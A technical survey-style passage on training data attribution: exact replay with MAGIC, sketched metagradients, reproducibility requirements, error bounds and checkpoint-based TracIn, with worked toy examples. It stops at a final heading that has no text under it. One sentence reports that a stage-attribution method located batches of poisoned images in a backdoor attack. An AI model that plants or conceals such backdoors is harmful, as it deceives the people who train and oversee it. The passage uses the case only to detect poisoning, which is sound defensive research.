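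MAGIC therefore requires what Engstrom and colleagues call metasmoothness, meaning that a small change in the example weights changes the derivative only slightly. Doubling a small change in one weight should roughly double the effect on the output. To test a training routine, they train three models: one on the original data, one with a small perturbation and one with twice that perturbation. They check whether each parameter moves in the same direction at both steps. The measure runs from −1 to 1 and counts parameters more heavily if they move further.

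ResNet-9 trained more smoothly with wider layers, a scaled-down final output, and batch normalization (a step that rescales values inside the network) placed before the nonlinear operations instead of after them. The smoothest versions lost only a little accuracy.

Adam can cause infinite derivatives by itself because it divides by a square root, whose slope is infinite at zero. Quirke and colleagues used a version of Adam with a small constant inside the root and described that setting as sensitive.

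All of these change the training run, which is a problem for anyone studying a model that already exists. A log and some checkpoints can reproduce an ordinary run exactly, but they can't make it smooth. Rerunning it with different layers or a different optimizer constant would produce a different model.

As a workaround, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest treating the state after a few hundred updates as the starting point. A saved checkpoint does help here, since attribution can begin from it, but nothing can then be attributed to data used before that point.

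### Many queries from a few backward passes

MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute as training the model, for every query. One query on CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. But those methods can reuse most of their work for further queries. MAGIC has to start again each time, so 500 queries would need as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

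*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by mixing queries. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their scores. Fifty such passes can't determine 500 separate sets of scores, so Chen and colleagues estimate each query's scores by the closest combination of the 50 weighted sums.

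Finding the closest combination also requires knowing how well each query's unknown scores align with the measured ones. Chen and colleagues compute this using an idea from Gunn's *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026). They shift all the example weights in the measured direction and follow the effect forwards through training to the final parameters. One forward pass is enough for all queries, and it needs little extra memory because it runs in the same order as training.

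Their two algorithms choose the mixtures differently. MAGE chooses them to minimise the total squared error in recovering the whole table of scores, which favours queries with large scores. SPELL weights every query equally and chooses the mixtures to get a high LDS. The results below are for 500 queries, with 1% of the data removed. The language model had 92 million parameters, and the attribution covered only its fine-tuning on short children's stories.

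| Backward passes | Method | LDS, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | LDS, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One query at a time, the other queries estimated | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 50 | MAGE | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 50 | SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 | MAGIC for every query | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using a tenth of the backward passes gives a little under 40% of the full score. That is better than the alternatives with the same number of passes, but it loses most of the accuracy that made exact replay attractive. Someone who cares about only a few behaviours would do better to use the passes on those. The last row also shows how much the setting matters. On CIFAR-10, exact metagradients scored 0.91 here and 0.78 when 5% of the data was removed, while the fine-tuned language model stayed above 0.99 in both tests.

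### What has to match

All of this depends on the rerun matching the original. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025), a study of how to delete training data from a model by replay, showed that an exact match is possible for large models. On single GPUs with the software held fixed, reruns of continued training on Pythia 2.8B reproduced all 2,775,208,960 parameters and the optimizer state. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for checking outsourced training, reproduced 2,100 LoRA fine-tuning updates bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

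Both projects planned for replay before training started. Their requirements and those of Donaghy and colleagues' fully reproducible training run form a long list.

| What must match | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| Parameters, Adam's averages and the step count | The first new update already has the wrong size or direction |
| The examples in every batch, their order and their grouping | The gradients come from different data, or the same gradients add up in a different order |
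| Learning rates and other settings at each update | The steps have different lengths |
| Random seeds and the state of the random number generators | Augmentation crops or flips the pictures differently, and dropout switches off different units |
| Software versions | The same operation may turn into different machine instructions |
| Numerical precision | Rounding happens at different places |
| Processor type, and the order of summation within and across processors | Sums differ in their last digits |

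The log for this can be small. Abdullah X recorded 32 bytes for each small batch, including its seed, its learning rate and the update it belonged to, and kept a separate list of example identifiers. The program reset every random number generator at each small batch, so a replay can start anywhere, regardless of how many random numbers the earlier batches used.

Replaying a run with some examples removed requires further choices. Abdullah X replaced the removed examples with blank entries of zero weight, which left every other example in its original batch. Moving later examples forward to fill the gaps gave a different model in all four tests on Pythia 160M. If the loss is averaged over the batch, removing an example also changes the divisor, which rescales the other examples' gradients. If a whole batch is removed, Adam still changes the parameters through its running averages and weight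 decay, unless the program skips that update. Each of these choices defines a slightly different "model without the example", so the log must record which one the replay uses.

The last row of the table causes the most trouble because ordinary logs rarely record it. Computers round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right gives 1.00, because each small number is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and then 1.01. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel lanes, and how it combines the partial sums can vary with the chip, the batch size or even the timing.

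*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deterministic computation from reproducible computation. A deterministic computation gives the same result each time on the same machine in the same environment, and many software libraries have a mode for this. A reproducible one gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware, which is much harder to achieve. Chips differ in whether they round once or twice when they multiply and add, and in whether they treat extremely small numbers as zero. The same random seed produces different numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. The order of the data can also depend on how many GPUs share the work, so a log that records only the seed may not be enough to recover the batches.

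Donaghy and colleagues fixed all of these things for their own model, Open-1B. The data order depends only on the seed and the dataset, and the number of GPUs affects only which GPU reads which piece. They released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 of the 80,957 updates, and anyone can rerun any update on an ordinary computer and get the same bits.

### What repeatable arithmetic costs

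How much exact reproducibility slows training depends mostly on whether the rerun may use different hardware. On eight H100 GPUs, Donaghy and colleagues measured 288,000 tokens per second for standard 16-bit training of their architecture and 23,600 for the version that gives the same bits on every supported chip, which is about 12 times slower. They trained Open-1B with 8-bit integers instead, which reduced the slowdown to 6.8 times on eight GPUs and 5.2 times on 48.

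Repeatability on one kind of hardware has a much lower overhead. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of a widely used attention routine can lower throughput by up to 37.9%, and offers a better schedule that speeds up the deterministic backward pass by up to 1.28 times. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), rewriting GPU routines so that they always sum in the same order reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20% in one case, which concerned running a model rather than training it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes deterministic training routines with "minimal performance overhead" but gives no figure. Exact replay is therefore probably practical for a developer who keeps the same kind of hardware, and one frontier developer already has the routines for it. An outsider with different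 chips usually can't repeat the run exactly, even with a perfect log.

### An exact rerun and a similar run

Differences in the last digit matter early in training because they don't stay small. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that even extremely small disturbances at that stage reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model twice, using the same seed each time. The three models behaved only slightly more alike than models pretrained from different seeds.

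*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) provides similar evidence. It retrained Pythia-160M with the original code version and data order, but on 8 GPUs instead of 32. It then measured how well a trait passes from one model to another when the second is trained on the first's outputs. This transfer works best between closely related models. By this measure, the rerun and the released model were only about as close as models that share their starting parameters but not their data order. Other differences in hardware and software may have contributed.

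Kwok and colleagues report that this sensitivity fades quickly during training, so an imperfect rerun from a late checkpoint should stay closer to the original than one from the start. Reinforcement learning after pretraining is more sensitive to small differences. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), researchers changed only the shapes of the GPU calculations and the order of summation, and training went in a different direction, even though these changes would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Repeating the same configuration gave bit-for-bit identical results in all five runs, but moving to a different GPU model could change the model's output from the first training step.

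Training runs often change hardware partway through. One run in *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026), a robotics study, moved from an A100 GPU to an A10 and back, which caused two numerical breaks. In each of two other runs, two processes continued training from the same checkpoint for about two days. Every saved state was a valid continuation, but the seeds could no longer reproduce the runs bit for bit. To replay such runs, the log would have to record which chip ran each stretch and which process saved each checkpoint.

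With more than one resumable checkpoint, researchers can test a replay by rerunning training from one checkpoint to the next and comparing every number with the saved state. If all the numbers match, the recovered states in between are almost certainly the original ones. If they don't, attribution through that stretch is an approximation, even if the derivatives are computed exactly. The next stretch can still start from a saved checkpoint, so the drift does not build up over the whole run.

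A rerun that doesn't reproduce the saved checkpoints is still a valid training run, but it produces a different model. MAGIC would give the exact metagradient for that model. Ilyas and Engstrom note that these scores, averaged over many such runs, estimate the effect of removing an example on models trained this way. That is enough for choosing the next model's data, but it doesn't show that a particular file caused the released model's behaviour, because that file may have had a different effect in the original run.

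## Does a complete history guarantee a correct attribution?

A complete history is enough to compute the exact derivative of the model's behaviour with respect to an example's weight. That derivative describes the effect of a tiny reduction in the weight, but removing the example is a much larger change. Later updates can also enlarge the difference between the original run and a run without the example, until the derivative computed along the original run no longer describes that difference.

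### How an exact derivative can be wrong

Suppose a model has only one parameter, θ, and one example moves it from −0.1 to 0.1. Every later batch has the loss ¼(θ² − 1)², which is lowest at −1 and at 1. The learning rate is 0.5.

| Later updates | θ with the example | θ without it | True effect of removal | Effect predicted by the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | −0.100 | −0.200 | −0.200 |
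| 5 | 0.659 | −0.659 | −1.317 | −0.965 |
| 9 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −2.000 | −0.0002 |

The curvature is negative near zero, where each update widens the gap between the runs by almost half, and positive near 1, where small displacements die out. The derivative is correct, since θ would still have reached 1 if the example's push had been slightly weaker. But removing the whole push leaves θ on the other side of zero, and training then takes it to −1. The prediction is therefore wrong by a factor of about ten thousand, even though every state, batch and setting was recorded.

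### The effect of a whole stage

In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang and colleagues derived a limit on this kind of error. Their method, AA-Score, attributes behaviour to stages of training, such as pretraining or a round of fine-tuning, by estimating how the final model would differ without the updates from a given stage.

AA-Score assumes SGD with momentum and weight decay. The optimizer keeps a velocity $v$, which accumulates past gradients, and updates the model by

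$$v_{k+1} = \mu v_k + g_k + \lambda\theta_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k v_{k+1}$$

where $g_k$ is the batch gradient, μ sets how much velocity carries over and λ is the weight decay. The state therefore has two parts, θ and $v$. Skipping an update removes exactly the change it made to both, and the record supplies that change. A matrix then carries the difference forward through each later update:

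$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta\theta_{k+1}\\ \Delta v_{k+1}\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} I-\eta_k(H_k+\lambda I) & -\eta_k\mu I\\ H_k+\lambda I & \mu I\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\Delta\theta_k\\ \Delta v_k\end{pmatrix}$$

The top left entry is the factor from the SGD formula, with weight decay added. The bottom row describes how a change in the parameters alters the velocity, and the top right entry describes how the velocity then moves the parameters. In a one-parameter model with curvature 1, a learning rate of 0.5, μ = 0.9 and no weight decay, a parameter difference of 1 becomes 0.5, then −0.2, then −0.73 over three updates. Without momentum it would end at 0.125, so leaving out the velocity would give the effect the wrong sign.

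Zhang and colleagues add up the effects of all the updates in a stage. The result doesn't depend on the query, so they compute it once and then need only a dot product with each query's gradient.

They tested the scores by retraining without a stage and correlating predicted and actual effects across test examples. The average correlation was 0.95 on handwritten digits. The table gives results for three harder tasks, each with three stages. The figures in brackets are for Wang and colleagues' SGD-based method, adapted to stages.

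| Task | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs of faces | 0.55 (0.44) | 0.70 (0.63) | 0.84 (0.42) |
| Toxicity of online comments | 0.86 (0.78) | 0.98 (0.96) | 0.97 (0.85) |
| Enlarged hearts in chest X-rays | 0.93 (0.96) | 0.98 (0.95) | 0.74 (0.70) |

These correlations measure how well the method predicts which test examples a stage helped most. Like the LDS, they don't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. The third stage's effect also doesn't need to be estimated, because the checkpoint saved just before that stage began is the model without it. Anyone who has that checkpoint can measure the effect directly.

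The scores can also guide repairs. Zhang and colleagues divided a run on the face photographs into ten stages and found the two that most strengthened the model's tendency to pick up gender along with hair colour. Retraining without those two stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113. The method works less well when the cause is spread across many updates. In a backdoor attack, it clearly identified batches of poisoned images, but it lost most of that ability when every batch mixed poisoned and clean images.

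### What the error bound means for early training

For a stage $S$ that begins at update $s$ in a run of $K$ updates, Zhang and colleagues proved that

$$|\text{true effect} - \text{estimate}| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,L_\gamma\, D_S^2\, e^{2\eta\Lambda(K-s)}$$

$D_S$ is the total size of the changes the stage's updates made to the state, and η is the highest learning rate. Λ measures instability, in that one update multiplies the distance between two nearby runs by at most $e^{\eta\Lambda}$. The factor $L_\gamma$ depends on how quickly the curvature and the query's output change, and it grows in proportion to the number of remaining updates. The exponent contains a 2 because the straight-line approximation ignores terms that grow with the square of the distance between the runs.

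If ηΛ is 0.001, each update can stretch a difference by 0.1%. The exponential factor is 7.4 with 1,000 updates remaining and 485 million with 10,000 remaining. The earliest stage of training has the most updates after it, and learning rates are often higher then too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that early effects in unstable runs are "fundamentally hard to attribute".

The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so although it can't guarantee accuracy for early training, it doesn't prove that an estimate there is wrong. If later updates shrink differences, the true error may be small. Wang and colleagues' bound, under its own assumptions, doesn't grow with the length of the run. In the experiments, accuracy rises from the first stage to the last for the face photographs, but the X-ray scores are worst for the last stage, which has only 40 updates and no updates after it. The proof also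 treats the skipped stage as one block, while the score adds up separately computed effects, and the two are the same only for a stage of one update.

### Thirty thousand updates

The runs in those tests were short, and most attribution experiments on language models start from a pretrained model. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch and applied MAGIC to them.

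Half of the training text came from the web, and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats, which Lee and colleagues call families. Worked examples set out a calculation step by step in the format of the final test. Verbal procedures describe the same kind of calculation in English, and code traces write it as a short program. Primitive facts are unconnected sums and products, such as 88 × 2 = 176. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. All 200 test problems were of the second kind. The main 86M model solved 189 of them, and the 152M model solved all 200.

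MAGIC gave each block of 512 tokens a score. Over the 86M model's full run of 30,518 updates, the calculation overflowed. The vector that the backward pass carries from each update to the one before grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per update. The largest number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Starting from a size of 1 and growing by 0.45% each time, the vector passes that limit after

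$$\frac{\ln(3.4\times 10^{38})}{\ln(1.0045)} \approx \frac{88.7}{0.00449} \approx 19{,}800 \text{ updates}$$

The backward pass starts from the end of training, so the earliest blocks lose their scores. At this rate, the first 10,700 updates (35% of the run) would have no scores. At 0.5% growth, the share would be 42%. In the actual run, 44.7% of the block scores were infinite or undefined.

A number format with a wider range would avoid the overflow but would not make the scores useful. The largest finite score was 5.5 × 10³⁰, which implies that removing one block would change the loss by that much, when language-model losses are normally single-digit numbers. As in the example with two low points, the derivative may be right for an extremely small change in a block's weight but useless for predicting the effect of removing the block.

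Lee and colleagues then repeated an affected run bit for bit and limited the size of the vector during the backward pass. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Each figure comes from just 12 retrained subsets, too few to distinguish it from zero. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.2 from 12 subsets is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.7. That range excludes the near-perfect scores MAGIC gets elsewhere, but not a moderately useful ranking. Because limiting the vector means the scores are no longer the exact derivative, the test shows that this repair failed but provides little evidence about the unmodified scores.

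Changing the training itself didn't help either. A larger constant inside Adam's square root, which makes the update smoother, stopped the model from learning arithmetic. The model still learned it when Lee and colleagues limited the gradients during training or switched to the Muon optimizer. But they found no setting that let the model learn arithmetic and also kept the scores stable for the full run.

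### A hundred updates at a time

MAGIC worked much better over short windows. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints from the 152M run, trained each for 100 more updates and attributed only those updates. They then retrained from the same checkpoint with a random 1% of the blocks removed, and repeated this for 48 subsets.

| Starting checkpoint | Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS over eight queries | Range |
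|---|---|---|---|
| Update 1,510 | 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Update 2,114 | 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| Update 2,718 | 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| Update 4,530 | 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

A simpler method, tested on the same retraining subsets, did little better than chance. It takes the dot product of each block's gradient with the test gradient at the window's starting checkpoint, without following any updates. Its LDS ranged from −0.08 to 0.10 in four 86M windows and was 0.13 and 0.21 in two 152M windows, while MAGIC's ranged from 0.57 to 0.99 across the same six. The simple scores didn't predict the results of retraining, even though they looked plausible because they put arithmetic among the helpful blocks and web text among the harmful ones. Lee and colleagues also planned to test two other, more sophisticated checkpoint-based methods but got no scores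 from them within their computing budget.

The windows were new training, not parts of the original run. They used blocks that the original run hadn't yet reached, batches of 512 instead of 64, and a constant learning rate instead of a falling one. The high scores therefore show that MAGIC can explain 100 updates of this kind from a given starting state, but not that it can explain any 100 of the 91,553 updates that produced the 152M model.

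Lee and colleagues varied the window length and batch size for the 86M model. With 256 blocks per batch, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 updates, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. At 0.45% per update, the backward vector would grow only sixfold over 400 updates, so the predictions can fail long before the numbers overflow.

Batch size and horizon changed together in other comparisons. For a fixed amount of data, reducing the batch from 512 blocks to 64 raised the number of updates from 25 to 200. The LDS fell from at least 0.97 to 0.08, and either change could be responsible. Lee and colleagues didn't run the 86M window with 512 blocks and 100 updates, which would have separated the two, and they don't name either as the main cause. The comparison at 256 blocks kept the batch size fixed, so a long horizon is the more likely problem there. But the longer windows also processed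 more data, and most settings had only one seed.

### Why MAGIC succeeded elsewhere

Ilyas and Engstrom got near-perfect scores from the same method. Their runs differed from the full 86M run in length, smoothness and starting point.

| Run | Updates followed | Starting point | Examples or blocks per batch | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 600 | Untrained | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 152M language model, four windows | 100 | Checkpoints | 512 | 0.86–0.99 |
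| 86M language model, window | 400 | Checkpoint at update 2,755 | 256 | −0.08 |
| 86M language model, full run | 30,518 | Untrained | 64 | 0.17 and 0.22, after limiting the vector |

The full 86M run is about 50 times as long as the ResNet-9 run, which explains much of the contrast. But length can't be the only reason, because MAGIC succeeded over 600 updates of ResNet-9 and failed over 400 updates of the language model. Ilyas and Engstrom trained ResNet-9 with smoothing features that Engstrom and colleagues had identified. Lee and colleagues made Adam's square root smooth but otherwise used a more conventional recipe. ResNet-9's larger batches may also have helped, since each image contributes less to each update.

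Ilyas and Engstrom's GPT-2 and Gemma-2B runs started from pretrained models, and their workaround for other runs is to start a few hundred updates into training. The 400-update window began after 2,755 updates and still failed, so a late start isn't always enough. AdamW-influence also became less accurate over longer horizons in Deng and colleagues' tests.

The high scores and the failures are therefore compatible. Exact replay gives accurate attributions for some short, smooth runs, but nobody has yet shown that it does so for a full pretraining run. For long runs, a method that uses fewer resources should be judged by whether its predictions match the results of retraining, because agreement with the full-history derivative is a poor test.

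### The same data in another run

An attribution that is accurate for one run may not apply to the next. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or the constant in Adam's square root. The rank correlations between the scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Across different seeds, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as random selections would.

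Other methods show the same instability. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) reports that scores changed greatly with the random starting parameters, the data order or the batch size. In *f-INE* (2025), Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping the positions of just two images of the same class in the training order. One image received a high score when the network saw it early and a much lower score when the network saw it later. Across several seeds, influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all failed to identify the same examples as influential consistently.

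This variation is a problem for some questions but not others. If scores credit examples for progress during one run, they can differ between runs and all be correct. For instance, swapping the two identical examples in the earlier toy model would also swap their credits of 6 and 1.5. Scores for the effect of removing an example on one particular model can also differ correctly, because the example may have had a different effect on another model. Lee and colleagues' results support this reading, since block scores predicted the results of retraining within their own run but not in others.

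The variation does harm estimates of the average effect across runs, because scores from one run are a single noisy measurement of that average. With a correlation of 0.08 between runs, the standard formula for averaging noisy measurements implies that two independent averages would each need about 46 runs to correlate at 0.8. Someone who uses one run's scores to choose data for the next model has this problem even if the first run's history is perfect.

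An average effect also doesn't show how often the effect occurs. Panda and colleagues compare an example whose removal always changes accuracy by 0.1% with one whose removal changes it by 1% in a tenth of runs. The average effects are equal, but the first example matters more to someone who will train once, and the second to someone who will train many times and keep the best model. They propose measuring influence by how easily a statistical test can distinguish runs with the example from runs without it. Their algorithm estimates this from one run by using successive updates as samples, and it gave more consistent results across seeds. This estimate relies on the updates being nearly alike. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that influence functions arise in their distributional setting as a limit of unrolling, without the usual assumption that the loss has a single lowest point.

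A method's overall accuracy can be stable even when its individual scores are not. *dattri* (2024), which presents a software library for attribution, tested methods on models trained with five different seeds. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) varied little, except for methods that scored close to zero. A published LDS can therefore be a fair guide to how well a method works in a given setting, but it doesn't show that the method's list of influential examples from one run is valid for another.

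Patterns by family of data also carried over between runs. Lee and colleagues counted how often each family appeared among the most helpful and most harmful 5% of blocks, relative to its share of the data. They then removed whole families and trained for eight passes on the remaining data, with three seeds each. The frequencies below are from the window starting at update 2,114, and a value of 1 means a family appeared as often as expected by chance.

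| Data | Frequency among the most helpful blocks | Frequency among the most harmful blocks | Test problems solved after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text, a quarter of it removed | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Worked examples and primitive facts were common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so their high frequency among helpful blocks shows that individual blocks of these kinds have large effects in either direction, not that either family helps overall. The four arithmetic families rank in the same order by frequency as by damage from removal, but that would happen by chance once in 24 times, and removing code traces or verbal procedures was not clearly different from removing random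 blocks. Removing web text also raised the proportion of arithmetic in the remaining data, which may explain the improvement. Worked examples share the test's format, so the model may have lost the format as well as the arithmetic when they were removed. Primitive facts still ranked second on both measures, although they don't share that format.

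## How large is the error when checkpoints stand in for the steps between them?

Exact replay requires resumable checkpoints, a complete log and matching hardware, but many published models come with only a series of checkpoints containing just the parameters. TracIn, the credit-sharing method of Pruthi and colleagues, is widely used to trace behaviour with such checkpoints. It does not follow an example's effect through later updates, so it does not require computing curvature.

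### From the fall in loss to a score

Over a whole run, the fall in the query's loss is the sum of the falls at the individual updates:

$$L(q,\theta_0)-L(q,\theta_T)=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\left[L(q,\theta_k)-L(q,\theta_{k+1})\right]$$

If each update uses one example, that example gets credit for the whole fall. For larger batches, Pruthi and colleagues divide the credit with a straight-line approximation. For a short step, the query's loss changes by roughly the dot product of its gradient and the step. Under SGD the step is a sum of the examples' gradients, so the fall splits into one term per example. Adding the terms for every update that used example $z$ gives the TracIn score:

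$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{k:\,z\in\text{batch }k}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\nabla L(q,\theta_k)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_k)$$

A positive score means that the example lowered the query's loss. In the earlier model with two identical examples, the original scores 0.5 × (−4) × (−4) = 8 and the copy scores 2, but the loss actually fell by 6 and 1.5. The scores are too high because they are calculated as if the query's gradient stayed constant during each step, when it shrinks.

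Like SGD-influence, this formula does not fit Adam. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that adding momentum or adaptive steps would make TracIn much more complicated, when simplicity is its main strength. In practice, people mostly use the SGD form anyway.

The score needs the parameters at every update that used the example. Pruthi and colleagues therefore offer a second version, TracInCP (CP for checkpoint), which uses only the saved parameters $\theta_{t_1},\dots,\theta_{t_C}$:

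$$\text{TracInCP}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}\eta_i\,\nabla L(q,\theta_{t_i})^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})$$

Each checkpoint stands in for the updates since the previous one. The formula drops the division by the batch size $B$. If $B$ is constant, this only rescales the scores.

### What the checkpoint version assumes

TracInCP treats every example as if training used it once between neighbouring checkpoints. That is right if the developer saves once per epoch, but large language models train on much of their text only once or a few times. With 154 checkpoints, an example that training used once gets 154 terms, most of them computed at checkpoints far from the step that used it. *Simfluence* (2023) describes each term as a hypothetical estimate of how much the loss would have fallen if training had taken a step on this example at that checkpoint, when the batch probably held other examples.

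The formula also treats the learning rate as constant between checkpoints and each of the two gradients as nearly the same at the checkpoint as at the update.

A good log can correct the visit count and the learning rate. If it lists the batches, one can score each use of an example only at the nearest checkpoint and multiply by that update's learning rate. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) describes a version of TracIn that scores only the examples in the batches between checkpoints. But according to that paper, using a few evenly spaced checkpoints still treats many batches as a single update. A log cannot correct this error, because the gradients depend on parameters that were not saved.

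Using checkpoints reduces storage but not necessarily computation. Hammoudeh and Lowd say that TracInCP is usually slower than step-by-step TracIn because it computes a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint. If training uses each example once, ten checkpoints require ten gradients per example instead of one.

### Two separate errors

The straight-line approximation causes an error, called the first-order error, even when every state is available. If the query's gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance the parameters move, the first-order error at one update is at most $\frac{1}{2}\beta\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\rVert^2$.

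Checkpoints add their own. Suppose that the gradients of the query and the example both have length at most $G$, and both change by at most β per unit of distance. Computing them at a checkpoint $\theta_{c(k)}$ instead of at $\theta_k$ then changes their dot product by at most $2G\beta$ times the distance between the two states. If the log has supplied the right visits and learning rates, the remaining checkpoint error satisfies

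$$|\text{checkpoint score}-\text{TracIn}|\;\le\;2G\beta\sum_{k:\,z\in\text{batch }k}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{c(k)}\rVert$$

So the error is small if the gradients change slowly or the parameters stay close to the checkpoint.

Consider SGD with one example per batch, a constant learning rate and $m$ updates between checkpoints. Each step has length at most $\eta G$, so over $T$ updates the first-order error is at most $\frac{1}{2}\beta\eta^2G^2T$ and the checkpoint error is at most $(m+1)\beta\eta^2G^2T$. With checkpoints 1,000 updates apart, the limit on the checkpoint error is about 2,000 times the limit on the first-order error. Both limits are worst cases. In real training, steps change direction and partly cancel, so the parameters usually end up much closer to the checkpoint than the sum of the step lengths. But the comparison explains why a test of the first-order approximation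 is weak evidence about the checkpoint error.

Nobody can compute this bound from the checkpoints alone, because they show the distance between consecutive saved states but not how far the parameters moved from those states in between.

### A score with the wrong sign

The model in this example has one parameter, θ, which starts at 1. The model trains for 20 updates on the loss θ²/2 with a learning rate of 0.1, so each update multiplies θ by 0.9. The query's loss is (θ − 0.5)²/2. In the table, each checkpoint's weight is the number of updates since the previous checkpoint.

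| States used | Estimated fall in the query's loss |
|---|---|
| All 20 states just before an update (TracIn) | 0.079 |
| After updates 2, 4, 6, …, 20 | 0.001 |
| After updates 5, 10, 15 and 20 | −0.053 |
| After updates 10 and 20 | −0.099 |
| Actual fall | 0.053 |

The first-order error is 0.026, which makes the TracIn score about 50% larger than the true fall in the query's loss. The error from using checkpoints is much larger. With two checkpoints, the score has the wrong sign, which makes training that helped the query look harmful. Saving every fifth state doesn't correct the sign, and saving every second state still loses almost all of the score.

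The cause is that the query's loss first falls and then rises. It falls from 0.125 to nearly zero over the first seven updates, because θ is moving towards 0.5. Then θ passes 0.5 and keeps going, and the remaining thirteen updates raise the loss to 0.072. TracIn gives the first stage a score of 0.145 and the second −0.066. The checkpoints at updates 10 and 20 are both in the second stage, so the score computed from them leaves out the first.

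Using the checkpoint before each stretch instead of the one after it is no better. The checkpoints at updates 0 and 10 give an estimate of 0.447, more than eight times the actual fall. For the two later checkpoints, the bound above is moderately loose. With the separate limits of 1 and 0.5 on the two gradients, it allows an error of 0.61, while the real checkpoint error is 0.18.

This example is unfavourable to TracInCP because a single training example drives every update and the query's gradient reverses. In a real network, many examples push the parameters in different directions, and the scores only have to rank those examples correctly. How often real runs behave like this example has to be measured.

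### The original tests

Pruthi and colleagues tested the straight-line approximation on a small network with 240,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For 100 test images, they compared the actual change in loss at each update with the change the formula predicts for the whole batch, and found a correlation of 0.978.

That figure supports the approximation for single updates, but errors can add up over many updates. In the one-parameter example, the predicted and actual changes across the 20 updates have a correlation above 0.999, but the predicted total is 49% too high because the errors all have the same sign.

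They then measured the checkpoint error on the same task by correlating TracInCP scores with the step-by-step scores. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed with the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint did. Using more checkpoints improved the agreement, and for a given number, checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly did better than evenly spaced ones. Once the loss flattens, the gradients are small, so late steps add little to any example's score. If a run spends most of its time on this plateau, most evenly spaced checkpoints will fall there.

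The CIFAR-10 experiment tested how useful checkpoint scores are for finding mislabelled images, not how accurate the scores are. Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the training images a wrong label, trained a ResNet-56 image classifier for 270 epochs, and saved a checkpoint every 30 epochs. They ranked the images by self-influence, the score an example gets when it is also the query. A mislabelled image tends to have a high self-influence because the model can learn its label only by memorising it. TracInCP, computed on the last layer only, put more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the top fifth of the ranking, while influence functions and another method, representer points, each put less than half there. On MNIST, step-by-step TracIn found mislabelled digits slightly faster than TracInCP.

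Self-influence is an easy case for checkpoints. Each term is the squared length of one gradient, which can't be negative, so no choice of checkpoints can produce the wrong sign, as it can for scores between different examples. The ranking was also insensitive to how the checkpoints were weighted, which matters when assigning credit. Weighting them all equally gave similar results, although the learning rate at the last checkpoint was a thousandth of the rate at the first.

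The same experiment hinted that a single checkpoint can mislead. In the top tenth of the ranking, the checkpoint from epoch 30 found more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the one from epoch 150 found more mislabelled trucks. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the model learned different classes at different times.

### Rerunning parts of Pythia

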